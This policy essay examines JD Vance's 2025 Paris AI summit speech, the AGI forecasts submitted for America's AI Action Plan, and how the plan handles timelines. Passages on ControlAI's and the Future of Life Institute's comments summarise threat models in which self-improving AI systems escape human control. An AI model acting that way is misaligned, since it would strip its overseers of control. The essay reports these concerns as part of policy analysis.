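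Economists have made similar arguments for decades. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Fixed costs are one way regulation does this. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a $2 million audit. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 40 percent for a startup that takes in $5 million. The large company may be happy to pay if the cost keeps the startup out of the market.

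Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seems to have given the best example. In May 2023, when his company led the market, he proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. An incumbent can turn a licensing agency to its advantage more easily than any other kind of regulator, because the agency decides who may compete.

In an interview at the Paris summit, however, Altman said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to Adamson and Madhani. An incumbent's self-interest is as good a reason to distrust its requests for no rules as its requests for rules. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up* called the deregulatory plan that followed "a clear win for Big AI".

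The argument is strong against rules that apply to every developer, but weaker against rules that apply only to the largest. For general-purpose models, Biden's AI order required companies to report to the government only if they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached when he signed it. The "startups and the grad students" whom Vance promised to protect would not have had to report. But a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, so regulators would have to keep raising it.

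People outside the incumbent companies also asked for safety regulation. Bengio is an academic, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, does not sell AI models. Vance's "very often" allows for such exceptions, but he did not address the risks they warned about.

Even when Vance is right to suspect a company's motives, officials can't infer the size of the risk from those motives. A drug company may welcome expensive clinical trials because they keep out smaller rivals, but untested drugs can still poison people. Officials who distrust a company's account of a danger need their own way to check it. The Commerce Department already had an office for this, the US AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, but Vance didn't mention it.

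### Steam engines and workers

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and to Bessemer steel, the first steel that factories could make cheaply in bulk. Both changed the world over decades, but people remained in charge of them, and neither could design its own successor. Someone who expects AI to develop the same way will plan for factories, power lines and a long period of adjustment, much as the Action Plan later did. The only future date in the speech is 2028, in a forecast that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI that year.

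The history of steam does not support Vance's warning that "overregulation" could stop a technological revolution before it happens. Steamboat boilers exploded so often that Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852, and the 1852 law required pressure tests for boilers and licenses for engineers and pilots. American industry kept adopting steam power. Vance could reply that these laws came after the accidents, when legislators knew what had gone wrong. That is a reasonable argument for waiting when accidents are local and survivable, but a much weaker one for a system that its operators cannot stop.

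Vance's claims about workers bear more directly on how capable he expected AI to become. He said that AI "is not going to replace human beings" and that it "will never replace human beings." If he meant that AI will never be able to do most of what people do, he was ruling out AGI at any date, and he offered no evidence for that. He may have meant only that people will still have jobs whatever AI can do, which is compatible with AGI, since customers may prefer a human nurse or teacher to an equally skilled machine.

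Later in the speech he was more careful. He limited the claim that AI supplements workers to its "most immediate applications", and he said the administration refuses to view AI as a technology that "will inevitably automate away our labor force". That refusal is a policy position, not a forecast that such automation won't happen.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Vance's contrast between opportunity and safety exaggerated the earlier summits' focus on safety. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States and China both signed, opens by describing the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. It then warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop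 or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits.

Many of the companies had published their frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, but none presented them there, according to CSIS. They showed off new products instead. Vance stated the shift away from safety most bluntly, but it had begun before he arrived. France had renamed the event an "Action Summit" and focused it on investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries.

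The summit's declaration also had little on safety. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China, as signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments. The only AI risks it promises to "keep addressing" are those to "information integrity", such as misinformation. It does not mention loss of control or catastrophic harm, so signing it would not have committed the United States to do anything about either.

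The United States did not sign the declaration and, according to Law Gazette, declined to give its reasons. CSIS cites reported objections to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain also refused to sign, but complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with.

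A separate statement on military AI came closer to addressing control. It called for human oversight in warfare and restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and Britain also declined to sign it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*.

Some safety advocates also opposed the main declaration, for the opposite reason to the Americans. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reported that safety researchers had come to Paris expecting governments to respect what Bletchley had started even if priorities shifted. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* found some encouragement in the technical work at side events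 and in Britain's refusal to sign, which could mean that Britain wanted to defend the Bletchley legacy. Within days, though, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name when it became CAISI in June.

Supporters welcomed the speech as a change of direction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for moving away from "addressing AI as inherently a safety issue". Neither dwells on his qualification that safety concerns remain, and his audience had little reason to, since he attached no policy to it.

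### What the Action Plan took over

In *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), the law firm Mintz reported in February that Vance's four priorities would probably shape the plan. The White House included all four in the plan's introduction, writing that American AI should be the "gold standard", that the government should dismantle unnecessary regulation, that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias", and that American workers are central to its policy. Like Vance, it also mentioned theft and misuse together.

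The plan's introduction quotes one sentence of the speech. In Paris, Vance said that restricting AI's development "now" would unfairly benefit incumbents and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The White House introduced the quotation with its own words, "restricting AI development with onerous regulation". This narrows the claim, since Vance's sentence covers any restriction, including a light one. The White House also dropped "now", although the plan's chapter on regulation makes a similar point by describing AI as at an "early stage". Supporters of deregulation were already using the sentence. The R Street Institute had quoted it in its March comments on the plan.

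America's AI Action Plan is more cautious about jobs than Vance was. Its introduction says AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", but the plan also recommends retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. It calls on the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", which would be unnecessary if AI could never replace anyone.

The Action Plan omits the speech's "hand-wringing" line, its contrast between safety and opportunity, and its suggestion that companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves. The plan also includes a promise to monitor for unforeseen risks, which had no counterpart in the speech.

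## What the White House was told about AGI dates before it wrote the plan

Four months before it published the Action Plan, the White House had forecasts of AGI from responses to its request for public comment. Three organizations gave dates, ranging from 2026 to 2030, and two warned that people could lose control of the systems.

### The request and who answered it

In its notice inviting comments, the National Science Foundation asked for the "highest priority policy actions" for the plan. It suggested 20 topics, including chips, export controls and "risks". It did not list AGI or ask how fast AI would advance, although people could raise any relevant subject. Each person or organization could send one response of up to 15 pages, with a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". Officials promised only to take the comments "into consideration".

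On 24 April, NITRD (2025), the federal office that collected the comments, posted 10,068 of them. The White House (2025) announcement quoted Kratsios, who took the "huge volume" of responses as a sign of deep public interest in AI. On 29 April, NITRD asked for ideas for a separate research strategy covering the next three to five years, and said it would consider the same comments again.

Most of the comments were about copyright, not AGI. The Institute for Progress used AI to sort them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) and found that about 93 percent came from individuals. About 95 percent of those concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. The institute picked out the 721 submissions from organizations that it thought most likely to contain real policy ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 1,129 were about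 infrastructure and 605 were about evidence of AI's risks, with some counted under more than one topic. Frontier AI developers tended to avoid that last topic.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to give each comment up to two of six labels, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". It found that advocacy for safety was largely absent from industry, with the notable exception of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The labels are rough, since two language models agreed on only about 85 percent of them. They also don't record when a commenter expected AGI, so finding out what officials were told about dates requires reading the submissions.

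### The dates

In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI", the term it prefers to AGI, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks. The system would also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Anthropic based this forecast on "current research trajectories" and pointed to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but gave no data or probability.

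Anthropic stated the forecast more firmly elsewhere. The submission's introduction says that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In the summary on its website, the company said it expected that powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this view to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei had been more cautious in the essay, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.

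The nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, estimated that AGI was "potentially only 2-4 years away". Counting from its letter of 14 March, that is between March 2027 and March 2029. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) defines AGI in the text as AI that matches or exceeds humanity at every economically valuable task, and in a footnote as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The definitions differ because some economically valuable work, such as plumbing, is not mainly intellectual.

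ControlAI based its estimate on outside assessments of technical progress, talks with experts, private conversations with company staff, and public statements by the leaders of AI companies. As an example of these public statements, it cited Anthropic's plan to tell OSTP that very powerful AI might arrive during the administration. An official who treated the ControlAI and Anthropic forecasts as independent would therefore have counted some of the evidence twice.

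The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors faster AI development, gave two dates, which it presented as other people's forecasts. "Weaker" AGI, able to substantially replace the mental work people do at computers, might emerge "as early as 2026". "Strong" AGI, which would include robots able to assemble a car from written instructions, was forecast for 2030. The car test closely resembles a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, although the Metaculus version asks for a scale model, which is much easier to build.

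In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, gave no date for AGI but wrote that the American industry "approaches" it. He said China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, the only year he attached to the race. As evidence of progress, he wrote that computers once took 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark and now take one or two.

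Lehane also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under this scaling rule, if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, a second equal step takes the total to a hundred times. He argued that the spending pays off because the value of each step grows even faster. To get an AGI date from this argument for investment, officials would need to know how many steps remain and how quickly companies could raise the money, and he estimated neither.

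Google argued mainly from benefits and competition. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) called AI's potential "nearly unlimited" and welcomed the goal of dominance. Google's requests, as summarized in Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), included public investment, federal rules that would override state AI laws, balanced export controls and partnerships with national laboratories, none of which depends on a date for AGI.

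### Superintelligence and loss of control

ControlAI made the most alarming case. It argued that AI companies intend to hand their research to AI systems once those systems are good enough, that human researchers would then quickly lose relevance, and that after that "no country or company will be in control of what happens next". It compared AGI to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* and said superintelligence would threaten the survival of the United States whoever built it.

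The Future of Life Institute gave a similar warning without a date. Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, argued that systems able to improve or copy themselves could evolve beyond their original programming and become impossible to control. Van Beek, who had advised the Republican senator John Thune for 20 years, tailored his argument to the White House. His first heading urged Trump to protect the presidency from "power loss to an out-of-control AI". As evidence that the danger was approaching, he said companies were openly pursuing superintelligence and quoted one startup's website, but these aims don't show that the companies could build it.

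Although Anthropic gave an early date for AGI, it wrote mostly about misuse and theft. It reported that its newest model had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It also said that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious. Anthropic raised control in one bullet point near the end of its security requests, where it proposed that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study security requirements that might become necessary to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models".

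The Foundation for American Innovation warned that if everyone had a capable AI lawyer, lawful claims could swamp the courts. Drug applications could also swamp the Food and Drug Administration. Neither would require anyone to misuse AI or lose control of it. The foundation thought government could manage this only by adopting AI as fast as the private sector. It also warned of catastrophic risks from highly autonomous systems, and acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how near or severe those risks were.

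The risks Lehane discussed were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, spying, and Chinese models that might harm their users. He did not discuss loss of control or superintelligence.

### Requests and results

The table lists the main requests that relate to AGI or frontier AI and what became of each in the plan. "Without its reasoning" means that the plan recommends something close to the request but leaves out the forecast or argument about AGI behind it.

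| Submission | Date claimed | Risk named | Request | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Federal testing of powerful models | Adopted without its reasoning |
| Anthropic | Same | Too little control over highly agentic models | Study of security requirements | Dropped as a study, though the plan recommends research on control |
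| OpenAI, by Lehane | None; the industry "approaches" AGI | Chinese competition, cyberattacks, weapons | Voluntary partnership between developers and government | Adopted without the reference to AGI |
| Google | None attached to its main requests | State laws that slow development | Federal preemption of state AI laws | Weaker version adopted |
| Future of Life Institute, by Van Beek | None | Loss of control, superintelligence | Moratorium on uncontrollable systems; mandatory off-switches | Dropped |
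| Future of Life Institute, by Van Beek | None | AGI that replaces whole categories of jobs | Labor Department tracking of job losses | Adopted without its reasoning |
| ControlAI | AGI "potentially only 2-4 years away" | Loss of control, human extinction | Licensing, a ban on superintelligence, an international deal | Dropped |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Weak AGI "as early as 2026", strong AGI 2030 | Weapons, attacks by autonomous systems | Testing by the AI Safety Institute, including of foreign models | Adopted without its reasoning |
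| Foundation for American Innovation | Same | Same | Round-the-clock monitoring center; mandatory disclosures | Dropped |

The requests that survived are useful whatever the timeline, but a moratorium makes sense only if dangerous systems might come soon.

The requests that made it into the plan also imposed little on developers. ControlAI wanted an independent regulator to license any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which Biden's revoked order had only required companies to report. The Foundation for American Innovation asked for much less, a revised reporting rule that would cover only models well ahead of the rest. The White House adopted neither proposal. Officials who did not believe in short timelines might have made these decisions, but so might officials who expected AGI by 2027 and opposed regulation on principle.

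The White House could not fully preempt state laws on its own, because overriding them takes an act of Congress, as Lehane noted in a footnote. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, agencies under the plan would instead consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, and could limit money to states whose rules would make the funding less effective.

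### What the submissions prove

Anthropic's forecast of AGI dates reached the White House's comment address on 6 March, and the government had published all the submissions by late April, while officials were still working on the plan. A lack of forecasts therefore cannot explain why the plan omits AGI dates.

The officials who wrote the plan may not have read the forecasts, or may not have believed them. About 755 submissions came from organizations, and at 15 pages each they could have run to more than 11,000 pages. Ball arrived after the deadline and, by his own account, had already done most of his research. When NITRD posted the comments, it added a disclaimer that they did not represent the government's views.

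Similarities between the requests and the plan's recommendations don't show which submissions influenced it. On the day the plan came out, Anthropic claimed in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. They do overlap, but other organizations had asked for many of the same things. For example, the plan's proposal for location checks on chips matches requests from the Foundation for American Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, and IFP listed location features among the common themes on export controls. The government could reuse comments without attribution, so the plan would not show whose ideas it had used.

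The number of comments on a topic evidently did not decide whether the plan covered it. Thousands of people wrote about copyright, the public's main concern. IAPP found that the plan does not mention it, although Trump discussed it in his speech that day. The omission of an AGI forecast that appeared in a handful of submissions therefore reveals little about how officials judged the forecast. Internal drafts or correspondence might show whether anyone proposed a passage on AGI and who objected.

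### How the forecasts have fared

By December 2026 it was possible to test some of the forecasts, at least in part. The result depends heavily on their wording.

In August 2026, Anthropic's website still described powerful AI as coming "in the next few years". It defined powerful AI as systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many fields" that could work on novel scientific problems for days or weeks. The 2025 definition had required Nobel-level ability in "most disciplines", so the new wording was less demanding on that point. It also no longer gave a date.

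This does not refute the forecast sent to OSTP. "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" leaves another year and gives only an early possibility. If powerful AI arrived in 2031, Anthropic could still say that 2027 had been possible. The 2025 version on its website, in which the systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", is much easier to test. It will be wrong if they have not appeared by about spring 2027, and the company's own expectations in August suggest that it was too confident.

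The Foundation for American Innovation's forecast of weak AGI "as early as 2026" also depends on what it means for a system to be able to replace mental work at a computer. Employers had not handed most office work over to AI by December 2026, but companies can take years to reorganize around a new tool, so a defender of the forecast could say that the ability came first. The foundation also wrote that AI seemed likely to surpass human performance "across most cognitive domains within the next year or two", meaning by March 2027. That claim looks reasonable if "performance" means scores on tests of the kind Lehane cited, but much weaker if it means doing a whole job for months without supervision. The foundation did not specify which it meant.

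ControlAI's forecast window begins in March 2027. The foundation's date for strong AGI is 2030, and its forecast is the hardest of these to meet because it requires robots.

Anthropic's predictions about risk have held up better, at least in Amodei's judgment. In 2025 the company expected "dramatic" advances over two to four years, particularly in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It said developers should have to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical national security risks. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation, comparing AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. He is judging his own company's prediction, so officials would want independent tests before accepting his conclusion. They could run those tests without first agreeing on what AGI is.

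If the plan had stated, as Anthropic's website did, that powerful AI would emerge by early 2027, agencies might have moved faster, which could have been useful even if the date proved wrong. But by late 2026, opponents of safety measures could have used the approaching deadline to discredit the whole subject. The White House would also have had to answer for a prediction it could not check, made by a company that sells the technology and gains from the belief that it will soon be enormously powerful.

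The White House could have reported the forecast without endorsing it. In one paragraph, it could have named Anthropic, quoted its four-part definition, kept the word "could", and noted that other experts expected a longer wait. CAISI could then have reported each year on how close models had come to each of the four properties. Officials would learn more from a report that models now worked unaided for days, but still couldn't run a laboratory, than from a dispute over whether AGI had arrived.

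Agencies could also tie decisions to evidence. IFP found several submissions that proposed government responses triggered by different future findings about risk. For example, the White House could have decided in 2025 to make testing mandatory once CAISI found that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The rule would apply as soon as CAISI made that finding, whether in 2026 or 2035, and developers would not be bound by it before then. This works only if testers find the danger before someone exploits it, which depends on how soon they start and how often they repeat the tests.

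## What the Action Plan says about time

The Action Plan mentions no year later than 2025. The White House wrote about the future in nearly every chapter, but always in vague terms such as "near-term", "emerging" and "over time".

The table sorts the plan's forward-looking expressions by whether they concern the actions officials wanted from agencies, the risks they expected from AI, or the abilities of future AI systems. It leaves out words such as "today" and "currently", which only describe 2025.

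| Subject | Expressions in the plan | Closest thing to a date |
|---|---|---|
| Federal actions | "near-term execution"; recommendations "this Administration can deliver"; "now is the time"; "rapidly pilot"; "as quickly as possible"; "as quickly as practicable"; evaluations for regulators "over time"; meetings "at least twice per year" | January 2029, when the administration ends |
| Risks | "novel national security risks in the near future"; "emerging and unforeseen risks"; "emerging threats" to infrastructure; workers at risk of "future displacement"; deepfakes, a risk that "has become apparent" | "The near future" |
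| Capabilities | AI at "this early stage"; "nascent capabilities" in science; the "next generation of AI breakthroughs"; "vastly expanded capabilities" that systems "could have in the future"; inventions "for which terminology does not yet exist" | None |

The Action Plan calls AI too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Officials evidently expected the technology to advance much further, but the phrase is consistent with expecting AGI in three years or in thirty. The plan also mentions "vastly expanded capabilities" when arguing that agencies will probably use AI with their most secret data and should secure their data centers accordingly. That argument doesn't depend on when the capabilities arrive.

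### Actions without deadlines

None of the plan's 103 recommended actions has a deadline. The only figure for time in them is for meetings on AI evaluation, which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, should hold at least twice a year. CSET's (2025) "Provision and Timeline Tracker" for the plan has fields for the responsible agency, the supporting agencies and the type of action, but none for dates.

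The White House did set deadlines in the three orders that Trump signed the same day. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) lists the deadlines. Agencies had 10 days to identify existing exemptions from environmental review that could speed up data center construction, and the Environmental Protection Agency had 180 days to issue guidance on building on polluted sites. The White House budget office had 120 days to write rules on buying ideologically neutral language models, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. The plan also covers these subjects, so the orders set deadlines for some of its recommendations.

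Unlike the orders, the plan only makes recommendations, as Ball pointed out in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. That explains why it has no binding deadlines, but not why it has no target dates, which a report can propose without legal force.

Officials gave differing timeframes outside the plan instead. The White House said it would take the actions "in the coming weeks and months", as MeriTalk and Construction Dive reported. Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump. Ball, then on the White House staff, wrote of one to three years.

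Kratsios's estimate proved too optimistic. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) examined the public record thirteen months after the plan's release and found that the administration had completed seven recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify the other 33. In June 2026, Ball estimated that 30 to 40 percent of his own mental to-do list for the plan was done, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

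The figure of seven out of 103 understates progress, because some work may be secret and some recommendations, such as regularly updating an assessment, never end. But most of the evidence the Wilson Center found was guidance, requests for information, grant announcements and the like. Agencies had made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something.

### Risks in the near future

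The plan comes closest to a timeline claim in its chapter on testing frontier models, where the White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...". Its examples were cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. A model can pose a novel risk only if it can do something that earlier models could not, so the sentence implies that capabilities could grow soon in at least these areas. But it specifies no level of capability, and "may" could mean almost any probability.

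In the same paragraph, the White House made a firmer prediction about rivals, writing that risks in American frontier models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries "will possess in the near future". It therefore expected any American lead in dangerous capabilities to be short. A short lead fits a long contest over ecosystems better than a race in which the first country to reach AGI wins for good.

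Ball, who drafted the Plan, later told The Cognitive Revolution that he had expected models with "scary cyber capabilities" in late 2025 or early 2026, and dangerous biological capabilities probably soon after. By that account, "the near future" meant less than a year to him. He was speaking after the fact, although he said he had publicly predicted much of this beforehand.

Events proved Ball right about cyberattacks. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that "major leaps in cyber and autonomous capabilities" had made the plan's emphasis on national security seem prescient. The plan deserves less credit than Ball does, because its phrase "the near future" would have been just as correct if the leaps had come in 2028.

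### The forecast the plan implies

Several of the White House's recommendations suggest that officials expected AI to change the country gradually. They thought the bottleneck "today" was slow adoption more than a lack of good models. If that remains true, better models will change little until organizations such as hospitals reorganize their records, staffing and rules, which takes years.

AGI might ease this bottleneck. People had to fit the AI tools of 2025 into their existing work, whereas a company could hire a system able to do an entire job much as it hires an employee. Some of the bottleneck would remain, because the White House also blamed slow adoption on distrust and complicated regulation, and both would apply to an AI employee. But a forecast of gradual change based on slow adoption assumes that AI will remain a tool for a long time.

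The White House also compared AI to "most general-purpose technologies of the past", economists' term for inventions that spread through the whole economy, such as steam power and electricity. The economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how American factories took about four decades after the first central power stations to gain much productivity from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. AI might spread just as slowly, but the White House used the comparison only to argue that AI needs chip factories, data centers and power, without committing itself to that pace.

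The Action Plan's recommendations for schools are better evidence. It recommends that the Labor and Education Departments and the National Science Foundation expand programs that interest middle school students in occupations such as electrician. A 13-year-old who joined such a program in 2025 and began an apprenticeship at 18 would qualify in about 2034 or 2035. Officials therefore expected the country to need newly trained human electricians in the mid-2030s. This means they did not expect capable and affordable robots by then, though they could still have expected an AGI that works only at a computer.

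The introduction's promise that AI will complement Americans' work also suggests gradual change, but in the chapter on workers the White House predicted that AI would "transform how work gets done across all industries and occupations". The White House also asked a new Labor Department research hub to plan for several scenarios, which it would have had less reason to do if it were sure that change would be gradual.

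Elsewhere the introduction is more dramatic and promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". This is a forecast of enormous change, but not necessarily of fast change. Britain's industrial revolution took most of a century and the Renaissance lasted longer, and three such transformations could overlap and still take decades.

The security chapters contain the strongest signs that officials thought AI might become extremely powerful. The officials wanted military and intelligence data centers to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is more protection than a system that only summarizes reports would need. They also recommended that the Defense Department arrange priority access to private computing power for a national emergency. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on its June 2026 interview with Ball link this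 recommendation to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the government would end up running its development. But the recommendation refers only to "a significant conflict", so an official worried about an ordinary war could also have written it.

Ball explained this mixture to The Cognitive Revolution by saying that he wrote for Washington readers both in 2025 and in the near future, when they might be "30% more AGI pilled", or convinced that AGI was coming. He hoped that they would reread the plan then and understand it differently. This account made him look far-sighted when he gave it, and dozens of agencies editing their own paragraphs could have produced a similar mixture by accident.

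Together, these passages imply that AI would soon become more dangerous in cyberattacks and weapons development. It would change the economy enormously, but only as fast as organizations could adapt and crews could build infrastructure, and most people would still have work. Much more powerful systems might also come, but the plan does not say when.

Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, saw the plan as focused on the near term and wanted a policy that looked beyond "the next quarter". That reading is right about AI capabilities, but much of the infrastructure pillar would not produce results until the 2030s. On release day, Ball described the aim as doing things in the near term "to advance American interests in the long term".

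### Three possible dates for AGI

AGI that cannot do physical work might arrive at the end of 2027, 2032 or 2045, and forecasters defend dates across this range. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that current trends put superintelligence only a few years away. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and recommended preparing both for its arrival next year and for its arrival after 2040.

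Agencies would have about 2.5, 7.5 or 20.5 years from the plan's release. The table shows what would be ready by each date if they had started immediately.

| Measure | Typical lead time | End of 2027 | End of 2032 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid expansion | Up to 3 years for better wires on existing routes, 5 for a power project, 10 or more for a long new line | Some better wires | New power projects, few long lines | Everything |
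| Electrician apprenticeships | 4 to 5 years | New apprentices working but not yet qualified | Several groups qualified | Students who were 13 in 2025 in mid-career |
| Chip factories | 4 to 5 years, sometimes much longer | Only those already under construction | Those begun by about 2027 | Several generations |
| Model evaluations | Weeks or months per model | Results for each major model | The same, with better methods | The same, if testers keep updating their methods |

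Measures that take effect after AGI arrives may still be useful. AGI would need chips and electricity, so a power plant that opened in 2030 would be valuable even if AGI had arrived in 2027. The only things it would have come too late to affect are who built AGI first and how carefully they did it.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its request for a grid connection. Long transmission lines can take much longer. SunZia, which runs from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to go from proposal to the start of construction. The White House recommended stabilizing the existing grid, getting more out of it, and then expanding it.

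Officials who assumed AGI in 2027 would have put nearly all their effort into the first two steps. They would have kept old power plants open, used companies' backup generators, and paid data centers to use less power at peak times. The plan includes all of these measures or something close to them. Nuclear fusion, which the plan also recommends, would have made no difference by then. Officials who assumed 2045 would have had time to build long transmission lines and reform power markets, and less reason to hurry environmental reviews.

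By August 2026 the Energy Department had announced about $1.9 billion for new wires and other transmission upgrades. Federal regulators had ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users such as data centers. The Wilson Center found no evidence that utilities had yet added transmission capacity or connected customers faster.

**Apprenticeships.** An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Apprentices work while they learn, so some of the benefit comes in the first year. An AGI that works at a computer would also increase demand for people who can wire data centers. The recommendation therefore holds up well under all three dates unless robots learn the trade. In June 2026, Ball thought that dexterous robotic manipulation might be solved in about eight months, according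 to The Cognitive Revolution's notes. Even if he is right, a robot that can handle tools in a laboratory is still far from one that a utility would trust to work on live equipment.

The value of the recommendations for office workers depends much more on when AGI arrives. The White House wanted schools and employers to teach AI skills, and rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. Both make sense if AGI arrives in 2045, because a bookkeeper who learned to supervise AI tools might use that skill for most of a career. If it arrives in 2027, the bookkeeper's new job could disappear within months of the old one. Officials who expected that would have considered retraining office workers for physical trades, or income support, which the plan does not cover.

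The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Intel announced an Ohio factory in January 2022, planned to open it in 2025, and later postponed its completion to 2030. The plan's two recommendations on chip manufacturing would adjust existing subsidy and research programs, so they could not bring a new factory into operation before 2028.

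If AGI were due in 2027, the important questions would have been who held the existing chips and who could steal the models running on them, so officials would have given priority to export enforcement, location checks on chips and secure data centers. The plan recommends all three but does not rank them above factory subsidies. Thirteen months later, the Commerce Department's standards agency had an initial draft on data center security that analyzed threats and offered basic recommendations, a pace that might be adequate for AGI in 2032 but is too slow for 2027.

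CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the plan came out and less than six weeks after DeepSeek released the newest of them. By August 2026 it had evaluated several newer Chinese models, one of them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. No other measure in the example produces results so quickly, and testing is useful whenever AGI arrives.

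Assuming an early date for AGI would still have changed how officials used the plan. At two meetings a year, federal testers and researchers would meet about five times before the end of 2027, compared with 15 times by 2032 and 40 by 2045. Five meetings are too few to develop a new field's methods. Officials would also have wanted to test models before developers used them internally. Ball now expects companies to make the most consequential decisions about AI before any public release, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes. Evaluations also matter only if someone acts on them, and the Wilson Center could not find out how agencies were using CAISI's results.

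### Where a slow arrival is built in

After leaving government, Ball argued for "robust" measures, which people are unlikely to regret whatever happens, over betting on a particular vision of the future, according to Wiblin's summary of his September 2025 interview with Ball. The Action Plan does well by that standard. None of the measures in the example would be wasted under any of the three dates, except some of the training for office workers.

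Ord has a different standard. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing a plan that "minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a planning mistake. The two standards can lead to different budgets. Suppose an official can fund only one of two programs. Apprenticeships bring 5 units of benefit whenever AGI arrives. A crash program to secure AI data centers brings 40 units if AGI arrives in 2027 and only 1 if it arrives later. Under Ball's standard, the official would choose apprenticeships because they never bring less than 5. But if AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, the security program brings 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 1 = 8.8 units on average. It has the higher average whenever that chance is above about 10 percent.

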